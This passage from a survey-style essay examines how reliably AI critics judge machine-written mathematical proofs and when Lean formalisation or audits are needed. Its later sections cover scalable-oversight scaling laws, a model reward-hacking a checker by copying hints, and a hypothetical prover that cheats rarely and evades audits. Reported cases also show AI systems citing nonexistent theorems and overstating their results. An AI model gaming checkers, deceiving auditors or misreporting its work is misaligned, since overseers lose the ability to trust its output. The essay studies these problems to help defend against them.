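Most of the error rates quoted so far exist because experts read the proofs and decided which were correct. When no available expert can do that, a developer can still count how many proofs a critic accepts, but the count doesn't reveal how accurate the critic is. If p is again the share of correct proofs, and a and r are the false-accept and false-reject rates, the critic accepts a share of

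p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

The developer knows only the critic's overall acceptance rate, which depends on three unknowns: the share of proofs that are correct, how often the critic accepts correct proofs, and how often it accepts incorrect ones. An acceptance rate of 30% could come from a perfect critic reading proofs of which 30% are correct, or from a critic that accepts 30% of proofs regardless of correctness, reading proofs that are all wrong.

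Comparing several critics helps in principle. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how often each of several observers errs, from their pattern of agreement alone, when nobody knows the right answers. The method assumes that the observers err independently. If every critic overlooks the same kind of gap, they all accept the flawed proof, and the method counts them all as right. The independence assumption is hard to defend after the 2026 olympiad, where critics from four companies overrated the same two proofs.

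Training on unchecked labels can also entrench a mistake. Suppose a critic labels 1,000 new proofs, of which 200 are correct. It accepts all 200, but it also accepts 40 wrong proofs because it misses the one kind of flaw they contain. One in six of the 240 proofs it labels correct is therefore wrong. A retrained critic that repeats the mistake scores 100% against these labels, while one that also catches this kind of flaw scores 96%. A developer who trusted the labels would discard the better critic.

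### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gave mathematicians hundreds of research papers but very few labels of whether the proofs are correct. The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given its model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%.

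About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the best of it leaves little room for dispute. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. But the code for about 38 of the 290 results does not state the main theorem. One example, from Xena, is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Kevin Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI went ahead while some of the formalisations were incomplete. He had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but by 12 November nobody had done them systematically.

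It remains unclear how OpenAI checked the other manuscripts before releasing them. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped formalise the proofs of an earlier set of ten results in Lean and accepted responsibility for their correctness. It published much less about its procedure in October. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that readers could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean then checked it, or whether the proof went back and forth between the two. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*.

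The procedure matters because some person or program chose which results to publish. Suppose the model wrote one wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it did not solve, and the checker passed 1% of them. About 36 wrong results would then have been released. Lean would have rejected any that came with a complete formal proof of the main theorem, so all of them would be among the 58% of released problems, about 216, that lack one. One in six of those would be wrong. The 1% is invented, but no outsider has a better figure.

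The sign error behind the three withdrawals came to light within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, a figure that is probably low because people had read so few of the manuscripts in those first days. When Nie and colleagues' system closely checked 11 of the OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes in all of them, though the main conclusions survived.

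The risk grows when one manuscript relies on another. A 62-page paper in the release is about whether an algorithm can decide, for any polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three manuscripts independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right is about 86%.

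Most of these topics have experts, but the experts may not be able to label the proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. She found OpenAI's proof of it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She had to ask OpenAI's model Astra what one central construction was supposed to achieve, and Astra pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. That proof has a Lean certificate, but if an expert reads a paper without one in this way, the expert's label is no longer fully independent of the models.

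### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians set research questions that they have answered but not published. Because the answers are known, grading the responses is about as easy as grading research mathematics can be.

In the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers' own trials of AI models produced confident proofs of all ten problems. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that only two were correct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts commented, OpenAI stopped believing that one of its proofs was likely correct but still thought at least five were. The organisers did not formally grade that round, and Harvard FAS reports that they found some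 of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report testing four systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They ran this second batch like a journal. They replaced the systems' names with animal names before passing the submissions to thirty referees, who met at Harvard for two days in June and received modest research funding for the work. The editors then settled on one verdict per submission. There were 39 submissions because a technical fault left ProofCouncil with only nine. Momus's developers also reported faults that spoiled parts of its run.

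| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions. ProofCouncil ran mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and could consult other companies' models when it was stuck. On the nine problems that ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone both attempted, ProofCouncil passed six, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four at about a thirtieth of the cost.

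The score depends heavily on how much revision a proof is allowed. Three of the ten problems received an essentially flawless proof from at least one system. Counting proofs that needed minor revisions raises this to seven, and counting those that needed major revisions raises it to nine. When some referees asked where the boundaries lay, the editors told them to treat a revision as minor if a competent specialist's fix would not need checking. This rule is sensible, but it requires referees to make a prediction about a repair that nobody has made. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, calls the threshold "somewhat murky" and gives the best system's score as six or seven. On Problem 8, the referees argued over whether to reject ProofCouncil's submission, which cited the literature for a fact that is not there. They thought the fact was probably true but would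 take substantial work to prove. A critic trained on such verdicts would learn the editors' rule as well as the mathematics.

The referees repeatedly found that submissions treated routine steps in great detail and rushed the hardest one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for Problem 4 deduced the result immediately from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 5, the model cited a real result but misstated its conclusion as holding everywhere. It holds only almost everywhere, meaning that exceptions are possible on a negligible set, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

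Some of the grading was easy because the referees knew the answers. Momus tried to prove false statements for Problems 1 and 8, and their falsity would not have been obvious if the questions had been open. But the referees also had to judge reasoning that was not in the human proofs. ProofCouncil solved Problem 5 by a different route from the problem's authors, and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

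Abouzaid and colleagues record no automatic grades, so nobody can yet say how a critic's verdicts would have compared with the referees'. The submissions and referee reports are public, so researchers could make the comparison, but the test would be small. A critic that rejected all 22 failed submissions could still have a false-accept rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence.

Expanding the test would take a lot of expert time. Thirty referees worked for two days on 39 submissions, which is about a day and a half of expert time per submission. At that rate, the roughly 400 OpenAI manuscripts without Lean code would take about 600 expert-days, and many of them are far longer than the 12 pages First Proof allowed. "Grading an AI-generated solution is kind of a painful, thankless task," Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett.

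### Training on easier proofs

Developers could train a critic on proofs that experts can grade and hope that it can also judge harder ones. The most encouraging evidence comes from problems with final answers. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model only on the three easier levels of a set of contest problems and found that it was also useful for judging solutions to the two hardest levels.

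In a related but less successful experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weak ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The strong models usually outperformed the weak ones, but on reward modeling they typically closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Judging proofs is more like reward modeling than like the language tests on which the method did better.

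Transfer from easy proofs to hard ones works only if both go wrong in much the same ways. First Proof gives reason to doubt this, because several of its worst submissions cited theorems that did not exist or did not provide the result the proof required. Contest proofs seldom cite research papers, so a critic trained on them gets little practice in catching this error. Transfer is also doubtful because GPT-5.5 rejected far more of the correct proofs in AdvancedMathBench once the problems reached the level of doctoral examinations.

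### Labels from Lean

Lean can label proofs that no person can follow. LeanPRM is the best evidence that such labels can train a critic of prose proofs, since its critic beat the same model trained on human labels. This works only if the prose follows the formal argument, which is less certain when a translator may repair mistakes without flagging them.

The formalised proofs also have to resemble the ones that nobody has formalised. *FrontierMath Erdős* explains that the obstacle to formalising a proof is often that it uses standard theorems Mathlib lacks. Most labels will therefore come from proofs in well-covered fields, and the hardest problems may have hardly any. The benchmark gave five AI systems 68 open problems, with up to $300 and 72 hours for each. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the others resolved none.

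OpenAI's release is a much richer source, with around 250 results whose Lean code does state the main theorem. Once someone has confirmed that the Lean statements match the prose ones, a developer could run a critic on the prose proofs and examine every rejection. But nearly all of these theorems are true, so the developer would learn little about false accepts. A proof that someone tried and failed to formalise can't serve as a known wrong example either, because it may still be sound.

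Examples of incorrect proofs could come from statements later shown to be false. If a statement is disproved in Lean, every earlier proof of it must be wrong, however convincing it looks. Attempted proofs of conjectures that turned out to be false would make a good research-level test of a critic, and no expert would need to find the flaws. This test would not cover wrong proofs of true theorems, such as Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem.

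### Planting errors

Someone who breaks one step of a correct proof knows where the error is without having to find it. Ospanov and colleagues altered USAMO solutions by hand in this way. The best evidence that training on planted errors carries over to natural ones comes from computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into programs and trained a critic to find them. When the critic was tried on bugs that a model had made by accident, human judges preferred its criticisms to those written by people in 63% of cases.

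Testers can also use planted errors to estimate roughly how many real errors remain, as software testers have done for decades. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a long manuscript. The critic finds 16 of them and flags 8 other errors that turn out to be real. If it catches real errors at the same 80% rate, there were 10 and 2 are left. If real errors are harder to spot and it catches only 40% of them, there were 20 and 12 are left.

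Planted errors are a good test of a critic only if they are as hard to find as natural ones, and they are probably easier. People can plant only mistakes that they understand, and the errors that matter most in superhuman mathematics are those that nobody has thought of. Nobody could have deliberately planted Kempe's mistake, for example, before it was discovered in 1890. A developer could train a model to plant subtler errors, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky prover, but someone would still have to confirm that each altered proof is wrong, because deleting a step may leave a gap that any specialist could fill.

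### Letting the critic label its own data

DeepSeek's labelling loop is the strongest case for doing without experts, because the system achieved a near-perfect Putnam score. But the loop depends on the critic finding every serious flaw at least occasionally.

That is most plausible where people could have checked the labels anyway. The Putnam graders could tell that the loop had worked, but no one could run such a final test on mathematics beyond the experts. Yang and colleagues' experience with unanimous verdicts is also discouraging. They had to throw away 12 of their 30 batches of labels, and they knew which ones only because people had checked a sample.

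### Oversight across a widening gap

All these methods ask a critic to judge work by a prover that may be more capable than it is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly this gets harder. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it watches, and give each a rating like a chess player's. If the overseer's rating is G and the system's is H, the overseer wins with probability

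1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. These ratings are specific to the game. As a model's general ability rises, its rating in a given role stays flat while it is very bad at the task, then rises roughly linearly, and levels off once it has mastered the task. Ratings in the overseer's role and the system's role can rise at different rates, so only some kinds of oversight still work when the gap in general ability is large.

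They also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Shorter steps are more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. If the top system is 400 points ahead of the first trusted model, and overseeing is as hard as deceiving, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. If overseeing is easier, by the equivalent of 400 points at every step, a one-step chain succeeds 50% of the time, a two-step chain 58%, and a four-step chain 52%. A chain helps only if overseeing is easier than deceiving, and only up to a certain length.

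Engels and colleagues tested nested oversight in four games. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, it succeeded 52% of the time in debate, 14% in the party game Mafia, 10% in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

None of the games involved proofs. The one closest to a critic's work was finding a backdoor, since in both cases one hidden fault spoils a long text, and it had one of the worst results. Proofs may be easier to check because a good critic can ask for a missing step, whereas a program doesn't have to come with an explanation. Wang's experiments with small provers also suggest that the gap isn't the only factor, because the quality of the critic seemed to matter more than its lead over the prover.

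Researchers could measure the curve for proofs directly. They would need provers and critics of many strengths, and a large set of theorems for which Lean can check the critics' verdicts. Plotting each critic's false-accept rate against the prover's lead would show how fast the rate rises over the range Lean can check. Extending the curve to proofs that nobody has formalised would still be a guess.

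## When can a critic stand in for formal checking?

A critic can replace formal checking when people will find its mistakes and can undo them before much else depends on them. A critic that is good enough for one job may therefore be unsafe for another.

| Job | Result of a false reject | Result of a false accept | Is a critic enough without Lean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in a draft | The author rereads a sound passage | The error stays in the draft | Yes |
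| Choosing proofs for experts to read | A correct proof goes unread | An expert reads a wrong proof | Usually |
| Training a prover | A sound method becomes rarer | The flaw becomes more common | Only with regular audits |
| Certifying a theorem | A true theorem goes unused | Later work builds on the mistake | Rarely |

Checking a draft is the easiest case, because a missed error leaves the paper no worse than it was. In a post in Proofs and Prompts, Gehrunger recommends running older papers through a model too. The main risk is that authors will skip a careful reading when the model finds no errors.

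When experts will read every proof the critic accepts, rejecting a correct proof is a bigger worry than accepting a wrong one. Nie and colleagues found that the best version of their critic could reject 57.8% of the wrong proofs in their research-level test without rejecting any correct ones. But if nobody reads the proof the critic selects, selecting it amounts to certifying it as correct.

When proofs are formal, developers can avoid recurring false accepts in training by using Lean's verdicts instead of a critic's. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* trained a 7-billion-parameter prover this way. The prover then solved 59.2% of a standard test set within 64 attempts, up from 56.7%.

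Certifying is the hardest case because errors add up. If a theorem rests on 100 lemmas and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance that at least one is wrongly accepted is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The theorem is less likely than that to be false, because some of those lemmas will be true despite their faulty proofs. Errors that share a cause would also cluster, so some theorems would contain several and others none. Still, if errors are independent, keeping the chance of any wrongly accepted lemma below 5% would require an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 per lemma.

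### Four conditions

Relying on a critic alone is defensible, even for training or certifying, if four conditions hold:

- The developer has measured how often the critic accepts wrong proofs by the current prover.
- Nobody has optimised much against the critic's verdicts.
- A more reliable method keeps auditing a random sample of the proofs it accepts.
- Mistakes are cheap to reverse.

A developer needs to know how often the critic accepts wrong proofs from the prover now in use, but this has usually not been measured. Most published false-accept rates come from fixed sets of proofs by other models. Experts can label the prover's proofs as right or wrong for contest problems, but seldom for research problems.

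Optimisation against a critic is easier to limit when choosing proofs than when training a prover. If a critic accepts 1% of wrong proofs, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 5% for five independent wrong attempts at a theorem and 47% for 64. A developer can also keep one critic for the final check and never train on its scores. That helps only with flaws that the final critic detects and the training critic misses.

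Reversing a mistake requires knowing what depends on it. Lean records which proofs use which lemmas, but a citation in a prose paper often doesn't show whether the new result depends on the cited one. If the mistake has affected a prover's training, the developer has to go back to a copy saved before that happened, and may not know when it happened.

Audits matter most, because they can reveal that one of the other conditions has failed.

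### How much does a clean audit prove?

Suppose a critic has accepted 50,000 proofs, and an auditor checks 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If 1% of the accepted proofs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the accepted proofs are wrong. When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of proofs checked gives approximately this bound.

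The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from a perfect score on a small sample. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) tested Theo, a system that writes and formalises proofs, on 32 random problems from a benchmark of undergraduate contest mathematics. Theo solved all 32, so they concluded with 95% confidence that it could solve at least 91.3% of the benchmark.

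A 1% bound is enough for many purposes, but the theorem with 100 lemmas would need about 6,000 clean checks. Even 300 checks would take about 450 expert-days at First Proof's rate.

The bound also assumes that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only half of them, the same clean audit shows only that fewer than 2% of the accepted proofs are wrong. Checking with Lean is stricter, but some proofs will be too hard to formalise. If 30 of the 300 are, the auditor has to count them as unresolved, and in the worst case all 30 are wrong, which is 10% of the sample. Leaving them out would make the audit look clean by skipping the fields where Lean is hardest to use.

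A clean audit goes out of date when the prover moves on to harder problems, where correct proofs are rarer. If a critic accepts 95% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the proofs it accepts are wrong when half of all proofs submitted are correct. That figure rises to about 17% when only 1 in 20 is correct.

Further training makes the audit out of date even if the problems stay the same. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accepted proofs contains a trick that the critic never detects. An audit of 300 accepted proofs has a 3% chance of including one. But if the critic accepts 256 proofs in each training step, the prover will be rewarded for the trick about once every 40 steps at first, and each reward makes it more likely to use the trick again. The audit was accurate for the earlier prover, but each new version that people rely on needs a new sample.

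Deliberate deception is harder to catch because it can do damage while remaining rare. A prover that cheated on 1 proof in 10,000 would pass the audit 97% of the time, and it might save the false proof for an important theorem. If it could tell when someone was auditing it, even a large sample would reveal little. Random audits also estimate an average, in which a minor exercise counts as much as a lemma that supports fifty papers. It is safer to formalise every proof on which a lot depends and audit the rest at random.

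### Correcting a prover with audits

Audits can also add information to training that a critic's scores lack. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this is necessary and how to do it. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic checker decides which answers earn a reward. Their theorems assume that the checker never changes and accepts every correct answer, along with some wrong ones.

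Let p be the share of the prover's answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is then p(1 − q). If training raises p from 60% to 70% but also raises q from 20% to 35%, the correct share falls from 48% to 45.5% while the reward goes up. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p).

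Moya and colleagues also show when q grows. It does so exactly when

L + qd² > 0.

Here d measures the difference between parameter changes that favour wrong accepted answers and those that favour correct ones. The second term grows with q because wrong answers earn more of the reward when they are already common. L measures a side effect of learning to avoid rejection. For example, a prover that learns the style of an acceptable proof may improve more at writing convincing wrong proofs than at writing correct ones. L can also be negative, in which case a small q may shrink on its own.

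In a small simulated problem, the outcome of training depended heavily on the starting value of q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When q started at 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. This is a good reason to audit before training starts.

Moya and colleagues then prove that the training record alone cannot guarantee a fix. The record includes every question, answer and verdict, along with all the prover's parameters. Suppose the checker accepts answers A and B, and one of them is wrong. The record would be the same whichever one it was. Making A rarer and B more common is the right change only if A is the wrong answer, and more verdicts from the same checker would not show whether it is. For the same reason, no monitor that has access only to the record can reliably detect whether any accepted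 answers are wrong.

This result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible case. Some monitors may still work, because knowledge about the task can rule out some cases. In mathematics, the requirement of consistency already provides some of this knowledge. If a critic accepts proofs of two contradictory theorems, at least one proof must be wrong.

Audits reveal which accepted answers are wrong. The simplest correction is to train the prover to produce those answers less often, but this can also make correct answers rarer, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the training update that would change the overall acceptance rate.

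Suppose a prover has two parameters. The rate of correct answers rises fastest in the direction (1, −1), and the rate of wrong accepted answers rises fastest in the direction (1, 1). Ordinary training follows the sum, (2, 0), which raises both rates equally. The correction reverses (1, 1) to get (−1, −1), then removes the part along (2, 0), which leaves (0, −1). A small step in that direction lowers the rate of wrong accepted answers and raises the rate of correct ones by the same amount, so the acceptance rate stays the same.

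Their main theorem is that, with a strong enough correction, wrong accepted answers become rarer and correct ones more common. It also gives a limit on q after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower limit on how well it works, and D is an upper limit on how hard training pushes towards wrong answers. The effect of the starting value q(0) fades, leaving at most D/(4λκ). If D is 0.4 and λκ is 2, for example, the long-run limit is 5%.

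The theorem requires audits that cover every wrong accepted answer the prover might write. It also uses exact calculations of how each parameter affects the prover, which real training only estimates. Moya and colleagues therefore tried the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every question included a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

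Earlier training had shown the model correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The researchers then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 16 answers per round, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | none |
| Checker's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | none |
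| With correction, auditing every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% | about 293 |
| With correction, auditing a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

Without audits, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers prevented this nearly as well as auditing all of them. The simpler correction also ended at 98.4% correct with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter, so the more careful method, which removes part of the push, did not improve the final result. But after five rounds with full audits, the more careful method had reached 85.0% correct, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

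The result is encouraging, but proofs would be a harder test. The model had one obvious way to cheat, which was common from the start, and the audits were always right. A subtle gap in 1 proof in 1,000 would seldom appear in a quarter-sized audit, so the estimated correction would be noisy. Current critics also violate the assumption about correct answers, since GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. Even for a run of only 320 answers, 72 expert audits of research proofs would take over 100 days, so only Lean could audit proofs fast enough for a large training run.

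### What formalisation costs now

If Lean can audit a critic, it may be simpler to have Lean check every proof. Until recently this would have taken far too much work, but Hales, who spent years formalising the Kepler conjecture, now calls autoformalisation "a practical reality".

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues give the most detailed costs. They formalised the main theorems of seven research papers, including two recent OpenAI manuscripts. At pay-per-use developer prices, the work would have cost $438 to $4,527 per paper, averaging about $1,950. They paid only about $1,200 in total because they used flat-rate subscriptions. The cheapest paper to formalise was OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory, which took 5,713 lines of Lean.

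These prices do not always include formalising the results that a paper cites. Theo formalised two of the papers completely, but for each of the other five it added one to three unproved statements as axioms, roughly as a referee accepts a cited theorem. The seven-paper total also covers only main theorems, and human experts had to check the formal statements.

Other projects have reported costs on a similar scale. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a library covering 24 papers in economics and computation, 20 of them complete, and reports about $16,400 of model use at list prices. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, used 30,000 AI agents to formalise a graduate textbook of over 500 pages in a week. They estimate that this cost no more than paying human experts would have.

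At the list price of $1,950 per paper, auditing 300 research papers would cost nearly $600,000. That is too much for most mathematics departments but affordable for a company training a prover. Formalising a single important theorem costs much less than refereeing it for months.

Checking that the formal statements match the original ones adds to the work of formalisation. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) automatically formalised 20 papers on mathematical optimisation. Lean accepted all 20, but four experts found that 21 of the 494 formal statements did not match the papers. In some cases the system had added an assumption because it could not finish the proof without it. The errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst, only 18 of 24 statements were faithful. The experts fixed all the errors, but each paper needed two reviewers who knew both the subject and Lean.

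### Coverage by field

Lean can check a theorem only after someone has defined the objects in it. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, measured how often Mathlib makes this feasible. They looked at all 207 papers the Annals published from 2020 to mid-2026 and wrote formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 of them, which took ten months.

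| Field | Papers | Main results stated in Lean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Group theory | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 | 15% |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| Topological groups and Lie groups | 16 | 0 | 0% |

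Some papers belong to more than one field. The team started with the easiest statements, so the table shows its progress rather than the limit of what Lean could express. But the differences between fields are real. The team judged that 40 of the 207 main results needed no new definitions, while 30 needed definitions that would be a major research project to write. Theorems about Riemannian geometry, Lie theory or automorphic representations often cannot yet be stated in Lean.

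Once a theorem had been stated formally, AI systems could usually prove it. The team released the 50 statements without proofs in August 2026, and by 2 October other people's AI systems had produced accepted proofs of 40 of them. Definitions are therefore a bigger obstacle than proofs, at least for theorems that already have a published proof.

Formal libraries have gaps in applied fields too. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) reports that convergence in distribution, a basic idea in statistics, entered Mathlib only on 29 October 2025. It also notes that a theorem may be in the library in a form that other proofs cannot use, so a list of topics overstates what is ready to use.

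AI can write missing definitions quickly, but people still have to approve them. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) says that at least two maintainers must review every addition to Mathlib, and that AI-assisted contributions are now surging. Some researchers build their own library instead. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a library its team built for their field, but says that the library is not yet up to Mathlib's standard and that the team's trust in the formal proofs comes mainly from Mathlib's carefully chosen definitions.

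### Critics and Lean together

Systems that formalise whole papers already use critics for the parts that Lean cannot check. In Theo, one critic checks the prose proof before any formalisation and flags unclear steps, such as a hidden case or an undefined term. The prover revises the proof until the critic flags nothing more or a limit is reached. This keeps Theo from trying to formalise an argument with an obvious gap.

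Another critic in Theo compares the formal statement with the original. It makes two comparisons directly. For two more, a model that has not seen the original translates the Lean code back into prose, and the critic compares that prose with the original. Theo removes the comments from the code first, because a comment could describe the intended theorem even if the code states a different one. Theo also tests each new definition by trying to prove familiar facts about it.

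This combination found an error that the referees of a leading computer science conference had missed. While formalising a paper by Pham, Theo produced a counterexample to a lemma that one of the paper's bounds depended on, and Lean checked the counterexample. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues had experts confirm the gap. The paper's main theorems may still be true, so Theo kept the bound as an axiom and proved the rest.

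*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that consults a paper's author while formalizing the paper. A critic first checks the paper's prose for errors and ambiguous statements. The author settles the unclear cases and decides on any repair that would substantially change a main result. The system starts work in Lean only after these decisions, and it consults the author again if a statement proves false.

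The developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, about estimating the effect of a treatment during extreme events, five of the seven results did not hold as printed. The critic constructed an example in which one formula gave 3/2 but the true effect was 3/4. The authors added the missing conditions, and all seven revised results now have Lean proofs. Lean could not have settled which repair to make, because the choice depended on what the authors wanted to claim.

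Critics are also useful for checking statements that people have written. After Browning and colleagues had written and reviewed their 50 formal statements, they asked Claude and GPT models to look for mistakes. The models found real mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team then corrected. For another seven papers, the models found missing assumptions, mostly trivial, that made the published theorem false as written. A false alarm wastes little effort, and a missed error leaves the statement as it was, so adding a critic does no real harm as long as people keep doing their own review.

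### Should formal proof become the default?

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and making formal checking the default would protect both. Jared Lichtman's Mathematics Autoformalization Project, launched in September 2026, aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. If it succeeds, mathematicians could cite formal versions of everything a new proof uses, and checking the proof would take even less work. Browning and colleagues expect autoformalisation to be important in how people review mathematics.

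The case for requiring formalisation by default is strongest for machine-written proofs. A company that can afford hundreds of attempts at a theorem can usually afford to formalise the one it selects, and asking it to do so is fairer than asking unpaid referees to find the mistakes. This requirement would also remove the incentive to write prose that fools a critic. The prover would still have an incentive to exploit weaknesses in Lean or in the formal statement, but those are easier to guard against than a critic's weaknesses.

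The case against relying on formal proof alone is that a Lean file can establish a theorem without helping anyone understand it, and a journal paper is expected to do more than establish a theorem. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, the mathematician Terence Tao argues that AI-assisted proofs often lack the story of how someone arrived at the result, which makes them unsuitable for traditional journals. In a Lean community discussion preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), he also distinguished two kinds of valuable output that mathematicians normally produce together, and a machine may supply only one of them.

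A critic can judge whether an explanation is clear, whether a definition is natural and whether a result is new, none of which Lean can check. Its judgments are fallible, but so are a referee's. The Decoder reports that Tao would like to see libraries of rough machine-written proofs that people refine into better ones. Lean could guarantee that the rough proofs are correct, while critics help people decide which are worth refining.

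Fields that formal libraries cover poorly also need critics to check correctness. Nie and colleagues paired their critic with a problem-solving system to work on relative Langlands duality, a part of number theory and geometry that relies on some of the objects Mathlib lacks. The system produced proofs of three open statements without a formal checker. The critic passed the proofs, and experts then confirmed them. Requiring formal proofs would have delayed these results until someone had formalized the missing definitions. But three successes are little evidence of how often the critic would pass a wrong proof in this field, and the results were safe to build on because experts had confirmed them.
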